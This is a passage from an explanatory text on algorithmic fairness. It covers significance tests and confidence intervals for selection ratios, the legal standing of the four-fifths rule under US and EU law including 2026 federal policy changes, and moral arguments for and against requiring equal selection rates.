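C(10, k) × C(10, 5 − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This gives 252 ways with no women, 2,100 with one and 5,400 with two, so a random choice would produce two women or fewer exactly half the time. The other half would produce two men or fewer. Five jobs can't be divided more evenly than three and two, so the two-sided p-value is 100%. It also follows that Firm 2 would fail the four-fifths rule whichever five people it hired.

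The table applies both tests to the two lenders and the two firms. The last two rows are explained below.

| | Lender | Small lender | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group selected | 240 of 600 | 24 of 60 | 30 of 100 | 3 of 10 |
| Protected group selected | 90 of 300 | 9 of 30 | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Selection ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| z | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
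| p-value from the z-test | 0.3% | 35% | 10% | 61% |
| p-value from Fisher's test | 0.4% | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.40 to 1.41 | 0.41 to 1.09 | 0.14 to 3.17 |
| Chance that random selection fails the four-fifths rule | 2% | 49% | 41% | 100% |

Raghavan and Kim rightly say the gap at Firm 1 is more meaningful than the one at Firm 2, but neither is significant at the 5% level.

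### Confidence intervals for the ratio

A test of significance shows only whether chance could explain a gap. A confidence interval also shows how large the underlying gap might be. The usual method for a ratio works with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

s = √[(1 − q₁)/(N₁q₁) + (1 − q₀)/(N₀q₀)].

For the lender, s = √(0.7/90 + 0.6/240) = 0.101. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 × e^(−1.96s) to 0.75 × e^(1.96s), or from 0.61 to 0.91. If an auditor repeated this calculation with many sets of applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying ratio.

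The lender's interval excludes 1 but includes 0.8, so the data are good evidence that the underlying approval rates differ, but not that their ratio is below four-fifths. With the same approval rates, the lender would need about 8,500 applicants before the whole interval fell below 0.8. An auditor who reports only that the lender "fails the four-fifths rule" overstates the certainty of the result.

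The corresponding interval for the difference is 3.5 to 16.5 percentage points. At group A's rate, group B's 300 applicants would have received about 10 to 50 more loans.

If a group has no successful applicants, the formula for the ratio divides by zero, but Fisher's test still works.

### False alarms and missed gaps

The four-fifths rule produces a false alarm if it flags a process that gives both groups the same chance. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer used simulations to study this problem in 2006. For simple cases, the false-alarm rate can be calculated directly with the method behind Fisher's test. The last row of the table shows how often the selection ratio would fall below 0.8 in either direction if an organisation selected the same total number of people by drawing names at random. The full-sized lender would fail the rule only 2% of the time, but the small lender would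 fail it about half the time.

Requiring a significant result as well as a ratio below 0.8 keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% or less, but small organisations will then rarely fail the test even if they treat the groups very differently. If the small lender's true approval rates were 40% and 30%, its gap would be significant only about 15% of the time, compared with about 84% for the full-sized lender. A non-significant result from a small pool is therefore weak evidence of parity. The auditor can enlarge the pool by combining several years of decisions, provided the lender used the same criteria throughout.

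Testing more groups creates more false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing each group at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect.

### Very large pools

With enough data, almost any gap is statistically significant. Suppose a national lender approves 40% of 60,000 applicants in group A and 39% of 30,000 in group B. The selection ratio is 0.975, yet z is 2.9, the same as for the original lender's 10-point gap, because the larger pool makes the standard error ten times smaller.

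Raghavan and Kim warn that tests on large data sets can pick up small, idiosyncratic biases that may not merit legal action. They cite an article by Rick Jacobs, Kevin Murphy and Jay Silva subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". A small difference in rates can still affect many people. At the national lender, the one-point gap amounts to 300 loans, ten times as many as at the original lender.

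The amount of data needed to detect a gap also depends on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim note that it takes less data to distinguish selection rates of 0.1% and 5.1% than rates of 50% and 55%, although both gaps are five points. The term p(1 − p) in the standard error is about ten times larger in the second case, so the z-test requires about ten times as many applicants.

An auditor therefore should not use the p-value to measure how serious a gap is. The p-value combines the size of the gap with the size of the pool, and the auditor needs to know each separately.

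### How a US disparate impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, and disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required employees to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the company could be liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

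Title VII does not cover loans, so suppose the lender's figures came instead from an employer's screening test, which 240 of 600 applicants passed in group A and 90 of 300 passed in group B. A case under Title VII has three steps.

1. The rejected applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Statistics are usually the main evidence.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
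3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Significance tests matter mainly at the first step. A z of 2.9 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the applicants must also connect the gap to the employer's test. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most of the better jobs went to white people. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and that the workers had to show which of the company's practices had caused the imbalance. In 1991, Congress kept that requirement but reversed the part of the decision that left workers with the burden of persuading the court that a practice lacked a business justification.

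Disparate impact differs most clearly from statistical parity at the second step. An employer can lawfully keep a test with a large gap if it proves that the test is necessary for the job. Employers often do this with a validation study, which may compare people's test scores with their later performance at work. Raghavan and Kim add that very few applicants win at the third step.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

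Raghavan and Kim explain that a selection ratio of at least 0.8 does not prove legal compliance, because the four-fifths rule has never been the legal test. Software vendors sometimes present such a ratio as proof.

Under the 1978 guidelines, enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The agencies also said the guidelines were not to be used to resolve individual complaints.

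In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted criticism of the rule and called it no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Lower courts have treated it the same way. A ratio below 0.8 has sometimes been enough for the first step of a case, but Raghavan and Kim cite several decisions in which it was not enough, particularly when the samples were small.

A ratio below 0.8 is not necessary either. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), police officers challenged a drug test that nearly all black and white officers passed, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. The appeals court still accepted the statistically significant gap as enough for the first step, and said courts should not treat the four-fifths rule as generally decisive.

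Courts have no fixed formula for deciding whether a gap matters. They consider its size and statistical significance, and some also ask whether it is large enough to matter in practice. The small lender's figures would probably not support a case by themselves, even though its ratio is 0.75. An employer with the national lender's figures would easily pass the four-fifths rule, but applicants could still point to a statistically significant gap. The outcome might then depend on whether the court considered one percentage point important.

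### Changes in federal policy

The US government has moved against disparate impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. The order's stated aim is to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The answer came on 9 June in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, concluded that they were not. It would keep the doctrine only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it set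 three limits on liability:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively related to the job.
- Plaintiffs must show, from the start of the case, that the specific practice caused the gap.
- Plaintiffs must prove that an alternative would reduce the gap and serve the employer equally well, including in its cost.

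The last requirement would make many cases harder for applicants to win. Under the statute's three steps, they need to identify an alternative only if the employer has justified its practice. The Office of Legal Counsel treats all three limits as essential.

The opinion did not change the statute. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, it binds only the EEOC. Crowell & Moring advise employers that they can still face liability. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can continue to bring cases.

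Several agencies have since changed their rules:

- On 6 July the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, one of the targets of the opinion.
- Later that month, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting regular reports on the demographic make-up of employers' workforces, and took comments until 24 August. It argued that the burden of the reports was too great.
- The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its regulations from 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.
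- In August the Federal Trade Commission scaled back its own use of disparate impact, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported.

The EEOC's plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines affects the four-fifths rule most directly. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes separate plans for the guidelines and the associated record-keeping duties. The commission expected to issue a final rule on the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the dates in such agendas are estimates. The record-keeping change must go through public comment first. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the rescission to the White House for review.

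Rescission would remove the EEOC's official support for the 80% threshold, but not the law that applicants rely on. It would also take away employers' best-established method of proving that a test is job-related. The National Law Review says courts may still find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive, and advises employers to keep their records. Without figures for each group, an employer could not find a gap early or defend itself well against a claim.

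### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions to reduce the disparity. The opinion's leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate impact claim. White firefighters sued for intentional discrimination and won. The office argues that the government may not pressure private employers into racial decisions that it could not lawfully make itself.

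It also objects to the cost of a defence. The guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a validation study, depending on its type. An employer that finds this too expensive may prefer to equalise its selection rates.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the central claim. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer can use any job-related requirement unless there is a less discriminatory alternative. She thinks this rule has improved hiring by leading employers to reconsider arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements. She cites a case the EEOC settled in 2021, in which a haulage company had rejected women as drivers because of a test it could not show was relevant. Many of the women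 had already done the work successfully.

Burrows also considers the doctrine one of the few legal incentives to check that automated hiring tools measure what the job requires. A claim based on intent is hard to bring against such a tool, since an employer may reject qualified people without understanding why.

There is some evidence of the pressure the Office of Legal Counsel describes. Raghavan and Kim report that developers of hiring tools often test for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them and rebuild the model until it passes the test. They suggest that one motive may be to avoid lawsuits. But the strength of this pressure depends on how hard it is to justify a practice. If the validation rules are too demanding, the government could simplify them without limiting liability to cases of probable intent.

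The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel now presumes that requirements such as a high-school education and a general ability test are job-related, but the Supreme Court rejected those same requirements in *Griggs*. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had rigidly segregated jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account of the facts is plausible, but the Court said that good intentions would not save a practice that worked as a "built-in headwind" against a group.

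A more recent decision, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), gives the office better support. In it, the Supreme Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office applies the same reasoning to Title VII. Burrows replies that the case concerned an electoral district deliberately drawn by race, whereas the employment provisions are neutral between races. Courts don't have to accept the office's extension of the ruling, but Crowell & Moring expect employers to use the office's arguments in future cases.

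Burrows and the office do agree that disparate impact law protects majority and minority groups alike, so a two-sided selection ratio matches the law better than a one-sided one.

### The school admissions case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that the district changed its admissions policy to consider poverty levels at applicants' previous schools. The share of places going to Asian American students then fell. A group of parents sued, arguing that the policy was neutral on its face but designed to admit more black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

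The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented among those admitted, compared with their share of applicants. This comparison is equivalent to a test of statistical parity, and the parents consider it the wrong one.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy reduces its share of places from 50% to 35%. A parity test finds no disadvantage, because the group's selection rate is still above average. But compared with the old policy, the group has lost 15 of every 100 places. If the question is whether officials meant to reduce the group's share, the comparison with the old policy seems more relevant, although a fall could also result from removing an unfair advantage.

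The Court will consider whether a group that claims to be the target of a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case therefore does not directly concern liability for unintended effects under Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

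### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The nearest equivalent in EU law is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar definitions for characteristics such as sex, religion and age.

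Under EU law, as in the United States, a claimant first shows a disadvantage and the other side can then justify it. However, the EU's "appropriate and necessary" standard is much stricter than the reasonable business purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel would accept. EU law sets no numerical threshold for the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate, because it lets judges consider the context.

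The *Seymour-Smith* case shows how much room this leaves for judgment. A British rule allowed employees to claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The ratio is 0.89, well above four-fifths, although women were 38% more likely than men not to meet the condition. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period. In 2000 a majority of the British House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the government won because it had justified the rule.

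In 2015 the European court took a broader view of disadvantage in *CHEZ*, a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district. Residents there could not read their meters, while customers elsewhere had meters within reach. The court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious or obvious. It is enough that the practice particularly affects people of a given ethnic origin. A company in the EU therefore cannot assume that a selection ratio above 0.8 means it has complied with the law.

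## Reasons to require equal rates, and the replies

Neither US nor EU law requires equal selection rates, so an organisation that wants to require them needs a moral argument. Some arguments would justify exact parity if their premises held, while others justify only a limit on the gap between rates or a duty to explain it.

### Labels that record past discrimination

Criteria such as equalized odds compare a model's decisions with the labels, which is a problem if the labels are themselves unfair. The argument for using parity instead has three premises:

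1. Some labels come from discriminatory decisions, so they understate how many members of the protected group deserved the positive decision.
2. A criterion that relies on these labels cannot detect the understatement.
3. Statistical parity does not use labels, so errors in them do not affect it.

The conclusion is that, where the labels are suspect, an organisation should judge its decisions by selection rates.

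Suppose the lender had no repayment records and trained its model on its loan officers' verdicts. Half of each group is creditworthy, 300 people in group A and 150 in group B, but by the officers' standards only 100 of the 150 qualify. A model that reproduces these verdicts perfectly approves 300 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. It makes no errors relative to the labels, so it satisfies equalized odds. Yet it refuses a third of the creditworthy applicants in group B and none in group A. A parity test would show the difference in selection rates, which are 50% for group A and 33.3% for group B.

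Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use this point to classify criteria in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a model that predicts its labels perfectly always satisfies it. Equalized odds is bias preserving, because a perfect model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. Statistical parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect model violates it whenever the labels favour one group.

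They also describe equalized odds as a form of conditional parity in which the label is the legitimate characteristic. Anyone who adopts equalized odds therefore accepts the label as a good reason for treating people differently, often without defending that choice. Even a label that looks objective may need a defence. For example, if an employer records who passed probation, some of the failures may reflect a hostile workplace, and the records cover only people earlier managers chose to hire.

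The argument depends partly on how one views existing inequality. *Privilege Scores* (2025) explains that bias-preserving methods assume a neutral status quo, meaning one free of real-world discrimination. Wachter and colleagues accept that a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality has no reason to object to preserving it.

The main objection is that statistical parity ignores the labels, including any accurate information in them. Zafar and colleagues use the p%-rule and recommend it when historical decisions are biased, but warn that it can mislead when developers know which past decisions were right. Even biased labels usually contain some information about the true outcomes, and Zafar and colleagues assume that theirs do, since otherwise there would be no point in training a model on them.

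However, parity restricts only the rates, and a lender can still use the labels to rank applicants within each group. In the example, the lender has to approve 50 more people from group B. If the officers held group B to a higher standard, the 50 creditworthy applicants they missed are next in the ranking, so the lender will approve all of them. If the officers instead turned people down for something irrelevant, such as their address, the labels may not help the lender choose among the 200 rejected applicants. A random choice of 50 would include, on average, only 12 or 13 of the creditworthy ones.

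An apparent loss of accuracy may also be misleading. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that developers measure accuracy against a chosen outcome that may be a poor stand-in for the truth. If the lender finds the 50 missed applicants, its agreement with the officers' verdicts falls from 100% to 94%, but its accuracy in identifying creditworthy people rises from 94% to 100%.

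Biased labels do not show what the correct rates would have been. If only 120 people in group B had been creditworthy, equal rates would have required the lender to approve 30 too many. By itself, the argument supports investigating the gap, or setting a limit such as a p%-rule where other evidence suggests that the labels are badly biased. Justifying exact parity also requires assuming that the groups are equally qualified.

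### Equal groups and unequal measurements

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) examine that premise in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the construct, which is the quality an organisation wants to base its decision on, from the observations it has. For instance, a university may care about determination but have only a questionnaire score. What counts as a fair decision depends on how the observations relate to the construct, and the organisation has to make an assumption about that relationship because it cannot observe the construct directly.

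One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the observations reflect the construct accurately, apart from small errors. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct. People who hold the second view usually attribute large observed differences to structural bias. Friedler and colleagues use this term for measurements that distort comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them, and they cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African American test takers.

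Suppose an employer uses a test with a pass mark of 110. Scores are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 15, but the average is 100 in group A and 95 in group B. The table gives two possible explanations.

| | The test understates group B's ability by 5 points | The test is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability (A, B) | 100, 100 | 100, 95 |
| Average score (A, B) | 100, 95 | 100, 95 |
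| Pass rate (A, B) | 25%, 16% | 25%, 16% |
| Pass mark for B that equalises the rates | 105 | 105 |
| Ability of a person in B who scores 105 | 110 | 105 |

If the test understates group B's ability, lowering that group's pass mark to 105 selects everyone in either group with an ability of at least 110. If the test is accurate, the same change means the employer accepts group B members with an ability of 105 but rejects group A members with an ability of 109. The scores are identical in both cases, so the employer cannot tell from them whether equal rates would correct an error or introduce one.

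The argument for parity is that if ability has the same distribution in both groups, and a fair decision depends only on ability, then fair decisions would select both groups at the same rate. Any gap must then come from the measurements or from how the organisation uses them.

Friedler and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for small differences. They measure the distance between two groups by how far, on average, people in one would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. In the table, the distance in ability is zero in the first case and 5 points in the second. Suppose the groups are within ε of each other in the construct and the organisation keeps their decisions within ε′. The process as a whole can then distort the distance between the groups by at most the larger of ε and ε′. To judge whether this is a lot, Friedler and colleagues divide it by the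 distortion within groups, which they keep above a small positive number δ. The result, which they call group skew, is at most

max(ε, ε′) / δ.

This bound holds however biased the measurements are, but it depends on the groups being nearly equal. Structural bias alone is not enough to justify equal rates. If a test exaggerates a real difference in ability, equal rates can discriminate against the more able group.

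A critic can object that "we're all equal" assumes what the argument needs to prove. Since nobody can observe the construct, an organisation that wants parity could always assume equality and blame the measurements for any gap. But the same objection applies to an organisation that trusts its measurements, because "what you see is what you get" is also an assumption about the construct.

To test whether the scores understate group B's creditworthiness, the lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse, then compare borrowers with the same score. If the scores do understate it, members of group B should repay more often than members of group A with the same scores. But this evidence may also be biased. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) repeats an example from Reuben Binns in which lenders let men delay their repayments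 more readily than women, so men and women who are equally good at repaying would have different credit histories.

This argument supports exact equality more directly than the other arguments for parity, provided the groups really are equal in the relevant quality. If they are only nearly equal, it supports tolerating a similarly small difference in rates. If an organisation merely suspects that its measurements are biased, the sensible response is to investigate them.

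### Differences that result from injustice

Friedler and colleagues mention another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the causes are outside people's control. They use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same. The moral arguments differ, since the first reading concerns errors about people's abilities and this one concerns how people came to have them.

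Both problems arose when England predicted school grades in 2020. Students could not take their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to predict their results. Wachter and colleagues describe how the algorithm matched grades to each school's past performance, so strong students at weaker schools received lower grades than they deserved. After a public outcry, officials raised grades in line with teachers' predictions. This corrected the measurement error but not the unequal schooling that had held some students back.

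Hertweck and colleagues separate these problems by distinguishing a person's potential at birth, the abilities they have developed by the time of the decision, and the measurements of those abilities. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever affects how potential develops into ability. In another example from Binns, women may repay loans less often because they are more likely to be single parents. That difference in repayment could be unjust even if the records of it are accurate.

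The argument from injustice can be set out as follows:

1. The groups started with equal potential.
2. Unjust circumstances have made one group less likely to develop the qualities that the decision rewards.
3. People should not lose opportunities because of circumstances for which they are not responsible.
4. Unequal selection rates would make them lose opportunities for that reason.

The decision-maker should therefore equalise the rates. Hertweck and colleagues combine this with the argument about measurement and conclude that an organisation should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

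The word "unjust" matters because people disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls's theory of justice permits inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation, as long as social class does not influence them and the institutions that produce them benefit the worst off as much as possible. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. People who agree on all the facts about a gap could therefore still disagree about whether it calls for parity.

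A luck egalitarian might reply that personal choices cannot explain a gap between whole groups. If two groups have equal potential but their members tend to choose differently, something the members did not choose has probably influenced their choices. Hertweck and colleagues take this reply seriously, but it will not persuade people who reject luck egalitarianism.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule with a hypothetical counterexample. Babies in two groups have the same natural risk of a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near factories whose pollution increases that risk. Doctors can predict the disorder perfectly and cure it before birth, but the treatment causes recurrent migraines. The groups have equal potential and the difference in their actual risk is unjust, so the rule calls for equal treatment rates.

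Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and the disorder would affect 30 babies in the polluted area and 10 elsewhere. Doctors who followed the perfect prediction would treat 3% of one group and 1% of the other. To equalise the rates, they would have to make at least 20 mistakes, by treating healthy babies, leaving sick ones untreated or doing some of each. Each mistake would harm someone and benefit nobody. Families in the polluted area have good reason to complain about the pollution, but no family has a reason to object to the unequal treatment rates.

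One could answer that this case is unusual because healthy babies are better off without the treatment, whereas nearly every applicant wants a job or a loan. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many familiar decisions are less uniformly beneficial than they seem. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it. If the lender achieved parity by approving 20 more people from group B, chosen at random from those it had refused, about 17 would fail to repay. The argument from injustice is therefore stronger for opportunities that people can use despite their earlier disadvantages, such as a training course, than for large loans.

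Another objection is that a lender or employer did not cause the injustice and should not have to pay for it. Wachter and colleagues cite several legal scholars who think EU law implies a duty to prevent indirect discrimination whether or not an organisation created the inequality, but acknowledge that no such general duty exists yet. Morally, an organisation can worsen an injustice it did not start. A refused loan may stop someone from starting a business, which then affects their next application. This is a good reason for the organisation to bear some of the cost of closing the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

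The argument justifies exact parity only if injustice explains the entire gap and the additional positive decisions would benefit the people who receive them. More often, it will support reducing the gap to within a tolerance. If unjust causes explained 6 points of the lender's 10-point gap, the argument would support reducing the gap to 4 points.

Räz (2021) defends parity more broadly in *Group Fairness*. Räz revisits the objections in two influential papers, by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and colleagues, and finds the case against parity "rather weak". Räz also argues that parity plays a distinctive role in fairness, and discusses how to balance it against other considerations. Much of the criticism does seem compatible with requiring parity. Dwork and colleagues, for example, imagine an organisation that deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify excluding the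 group later. This shows that a system with equal rates can still be unfair, but a defender of parity can agree and add further requirements. The objection that parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ is harder to answer.

### Goods that do not depend on merit

So far the arguments have assumed that the positive decision should depend on some quality, such as creditworthiness, and have questioned how people acquire it or how organisations measure it. For some goods, no such quality is relevant. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe four grounds for distributing goods that come from research on distributive welfare:

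- **Rights:** people have a claim that does not depend on their performance, as with political rights in a democracy.
- **Compensation:** some people need extra consideration because they face higher costs.
- **Reward:** people who contribute more should receive more.
- **Fitness:** goods should go to the people who can make the best use of them.

If everyone in the pool has the same claim to a good, everyone should have the same chance of receiving it, so the groups' selection rates should be equal apart from random variation. Unequal rates can be justified when the good is given as a reward or on the basis of fitness.

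Information about opportunities is a good candidate for requiring equal rates. Employers cannot judge the merits of people who never hear about a job, so it seems wrong to make merit a condition of hearing about it. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) illustrates parity with a similar case, in which the same fraction of black and white internet users see an advertisement.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal access to information. Suppose the lender has 6,000 customers in group A and 4,000 in group B, and tells 40% of group A but only 20% of group B about a new low-interest loan. In each group, a tenth of those told apply, which gives 240 applicants from group A and 80 from group B. The lender approves 40% of each group's applicants, or 96 and 32 people. An audit of the applications would find exact parity, although customers in group A were twice as likely to get the loan.

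One objection is that information is more useful to some people than to others. A job advertisement for a surgeon is useful to very few people, and Ekstrand and colleagues say that many search and recommendation systems distribute information on the basis of fitness. An advertiser can respond by requiring parity only among people with the necessary qualifications, which is a form of conditional parity. It should be more cautious about limiting the pool by predicted interest, because predictions based on past clicks may underestimate the interest of people who rarely saw such advertisements before.

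In this case, parity applies only to who receives the information. Dwork and colleagues note that clicks on an advertisement may be strongly correlated with group membership even if both groups see it at the same rate.

Merit also affects whether a random choice is acceptable. *This Thing Called Fairness* describes a hypothetical system that accepts 80% of men under its usual rule and then accepts women at random until their rate is also 80%. This satisfies parity but looks unfair, because it applies an arbitrary rule only to women. If everyone has an equal claim, however, a lottery that includes both men and women is a fair way to distribute a scarce good, and it gives each group the same rate on average. The lender does not need a lottery, because it could tell all 10,000 customers about the loan at little cost.

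The argument is harder to apply when it takes more resources to help one group. Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood in a city and its suburbs. Drones save more people per flight in the crowded city, so a system that maximises lives saved will send most of the drones there. If one demographic group lives mainly in the suburbs, its members will be much less likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think this is unfair even if nobody's choice of home resulted from injustice, because everyone has an equal need to be saved.

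Suppose, for simplicity, that one group lives only in the city and the other only in the suburbs, with 400 people stranded in each place. The rescuers have 100 flights, and each flight can save four people in the city or one in the suburbs. If every flight goes to the city, they save all 400 people there and nobody in the suburbs. To save the same share of both groups, they would have to send 20 flights to the city and 80 to the suburbs, which would save 80 people in each place, or 160 in total.

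Exact parity would therefore save 240 fewer lives, which is very hard to defend. Hertweck and colleagues favour a compromise between equal chances and the largest number of rescues. Equal claims are a strong argument for exact parity when the good is as easy to provide to one group as to the other. Otherwise, equal claims support a tolerance, and its size should depend on what must be given up to reduce the gap.

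### Parity as a reason to investigate

An organisation can use parity by treating a gap in rates as a reason to investigate, even if it does not believe that fair decisions always produce equal rates. This assumes only that gaps are more common where a process is unfair, and that the harm an investigation could prevent is serious enough to justify the effort.

Fleisher's theory in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* fits this use. People who test a system with a statistical criterion usually assume that every fair system will satisfy it. Developers who build the criterion into training assume that any system that satisfies it is fair. Fleisher argues that both assumptions have counterexamples for every proposed criterion, and concludes that satisfying a criterion is at most evidence of fairness and violating it is at most evidence of bias.

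Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 lenders treat a protected group unfairly, and that a gap in approval rates of at least 10 percentage points occurs at 60% of the unfair lenders and 15% of the fair ones. Then 12 unfair lenders and 12 fair lenders have such a gap, so finding one raises the probability that a lender is unfair from 20% to 50%. That justifies questioning the lender but not condemning it. Of the 76 lenders without such a gap, 8 are unfair, so a lender in this group still has about an 11% chance of being unfair.

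Fleisher adds that whether a result counts as evidence depends on what people know about the case. In the congenital disorder example, the unequal treatment rates are not evidence that the doctors are unfair, because everyone knows about the pollution and knows that the predictions are accurate. The lender's gap is more informative when nobody knows why its model gives group B lower scores.

Raghavan and Kim defend a similar role for parity tests in legal cases. They call the tests "aspirational", because a gap prompts people to ask why groups have different outcomes instead of accepting background inequality as normal. Wachter and colleagues likewise recommend that developers check for a significant disparity and, if they find one, ask whether it is justified.

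A supporter of parity may object that this requires too little, because an organisation could offer a plausible explanation for every gap and change nothing. Investigators therefore need to test the explanation. If the lender says its scores reflect the risk of default, it should show that they predict default about equally well in both groups.

An investigation can also reveal that a gap is unnecessary. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in the gaps they produce. Suppose the lender searches for alternatives and finds a model with the following results.

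| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, would repay | 210 | 200 |
| Group A: approved, would not repay | 30 | 28 |
| Group B: approved, would repay | 70 | 80 |
| Group B: approved, would not repay | 20 | 22 |
| Approval rates (A, B) | 40%, 30% | 38%, 34% |
| CV score | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Selection ratio | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Both models approve 330 people, of whom 280 would repay, so the lender loses nothing by switching. The alternative no longer satisfies equalized odds, because it approves 67% of the people who would repay in group A and 80% in group B. The lender would have to decide whether that matters more than the smaller gap in approval rates, but it could no longer defend the 10-point gap as necessary for accurate lending.

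## Reasons against requiring equal rates, and the replies

The lender's alternative model narrowed the gap without losing any repaid loans, but another lender might search and find nothing as good. When base rates differ, equal selection rates usually leave someone worse off, whether the lender, some of its applicants or people outside the process. An organisation can also reach parity without helping the protected group.

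### The conflict with equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, t, and the same false positive rate, f. Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates of the comparison and protected groups. Each group's selection rate is made up of approvals of people with the positive label and approvals of people with the negative label:

q₀ = b₀t + (1 − b₀)f = f + b₀(t − f)

q₁ = b₁t + (1 − b₁)f = f + b₁(t − f).

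Subtracting the second line from the first gives

q₀ − q₁ = (b₀ − b₁)(t − f).

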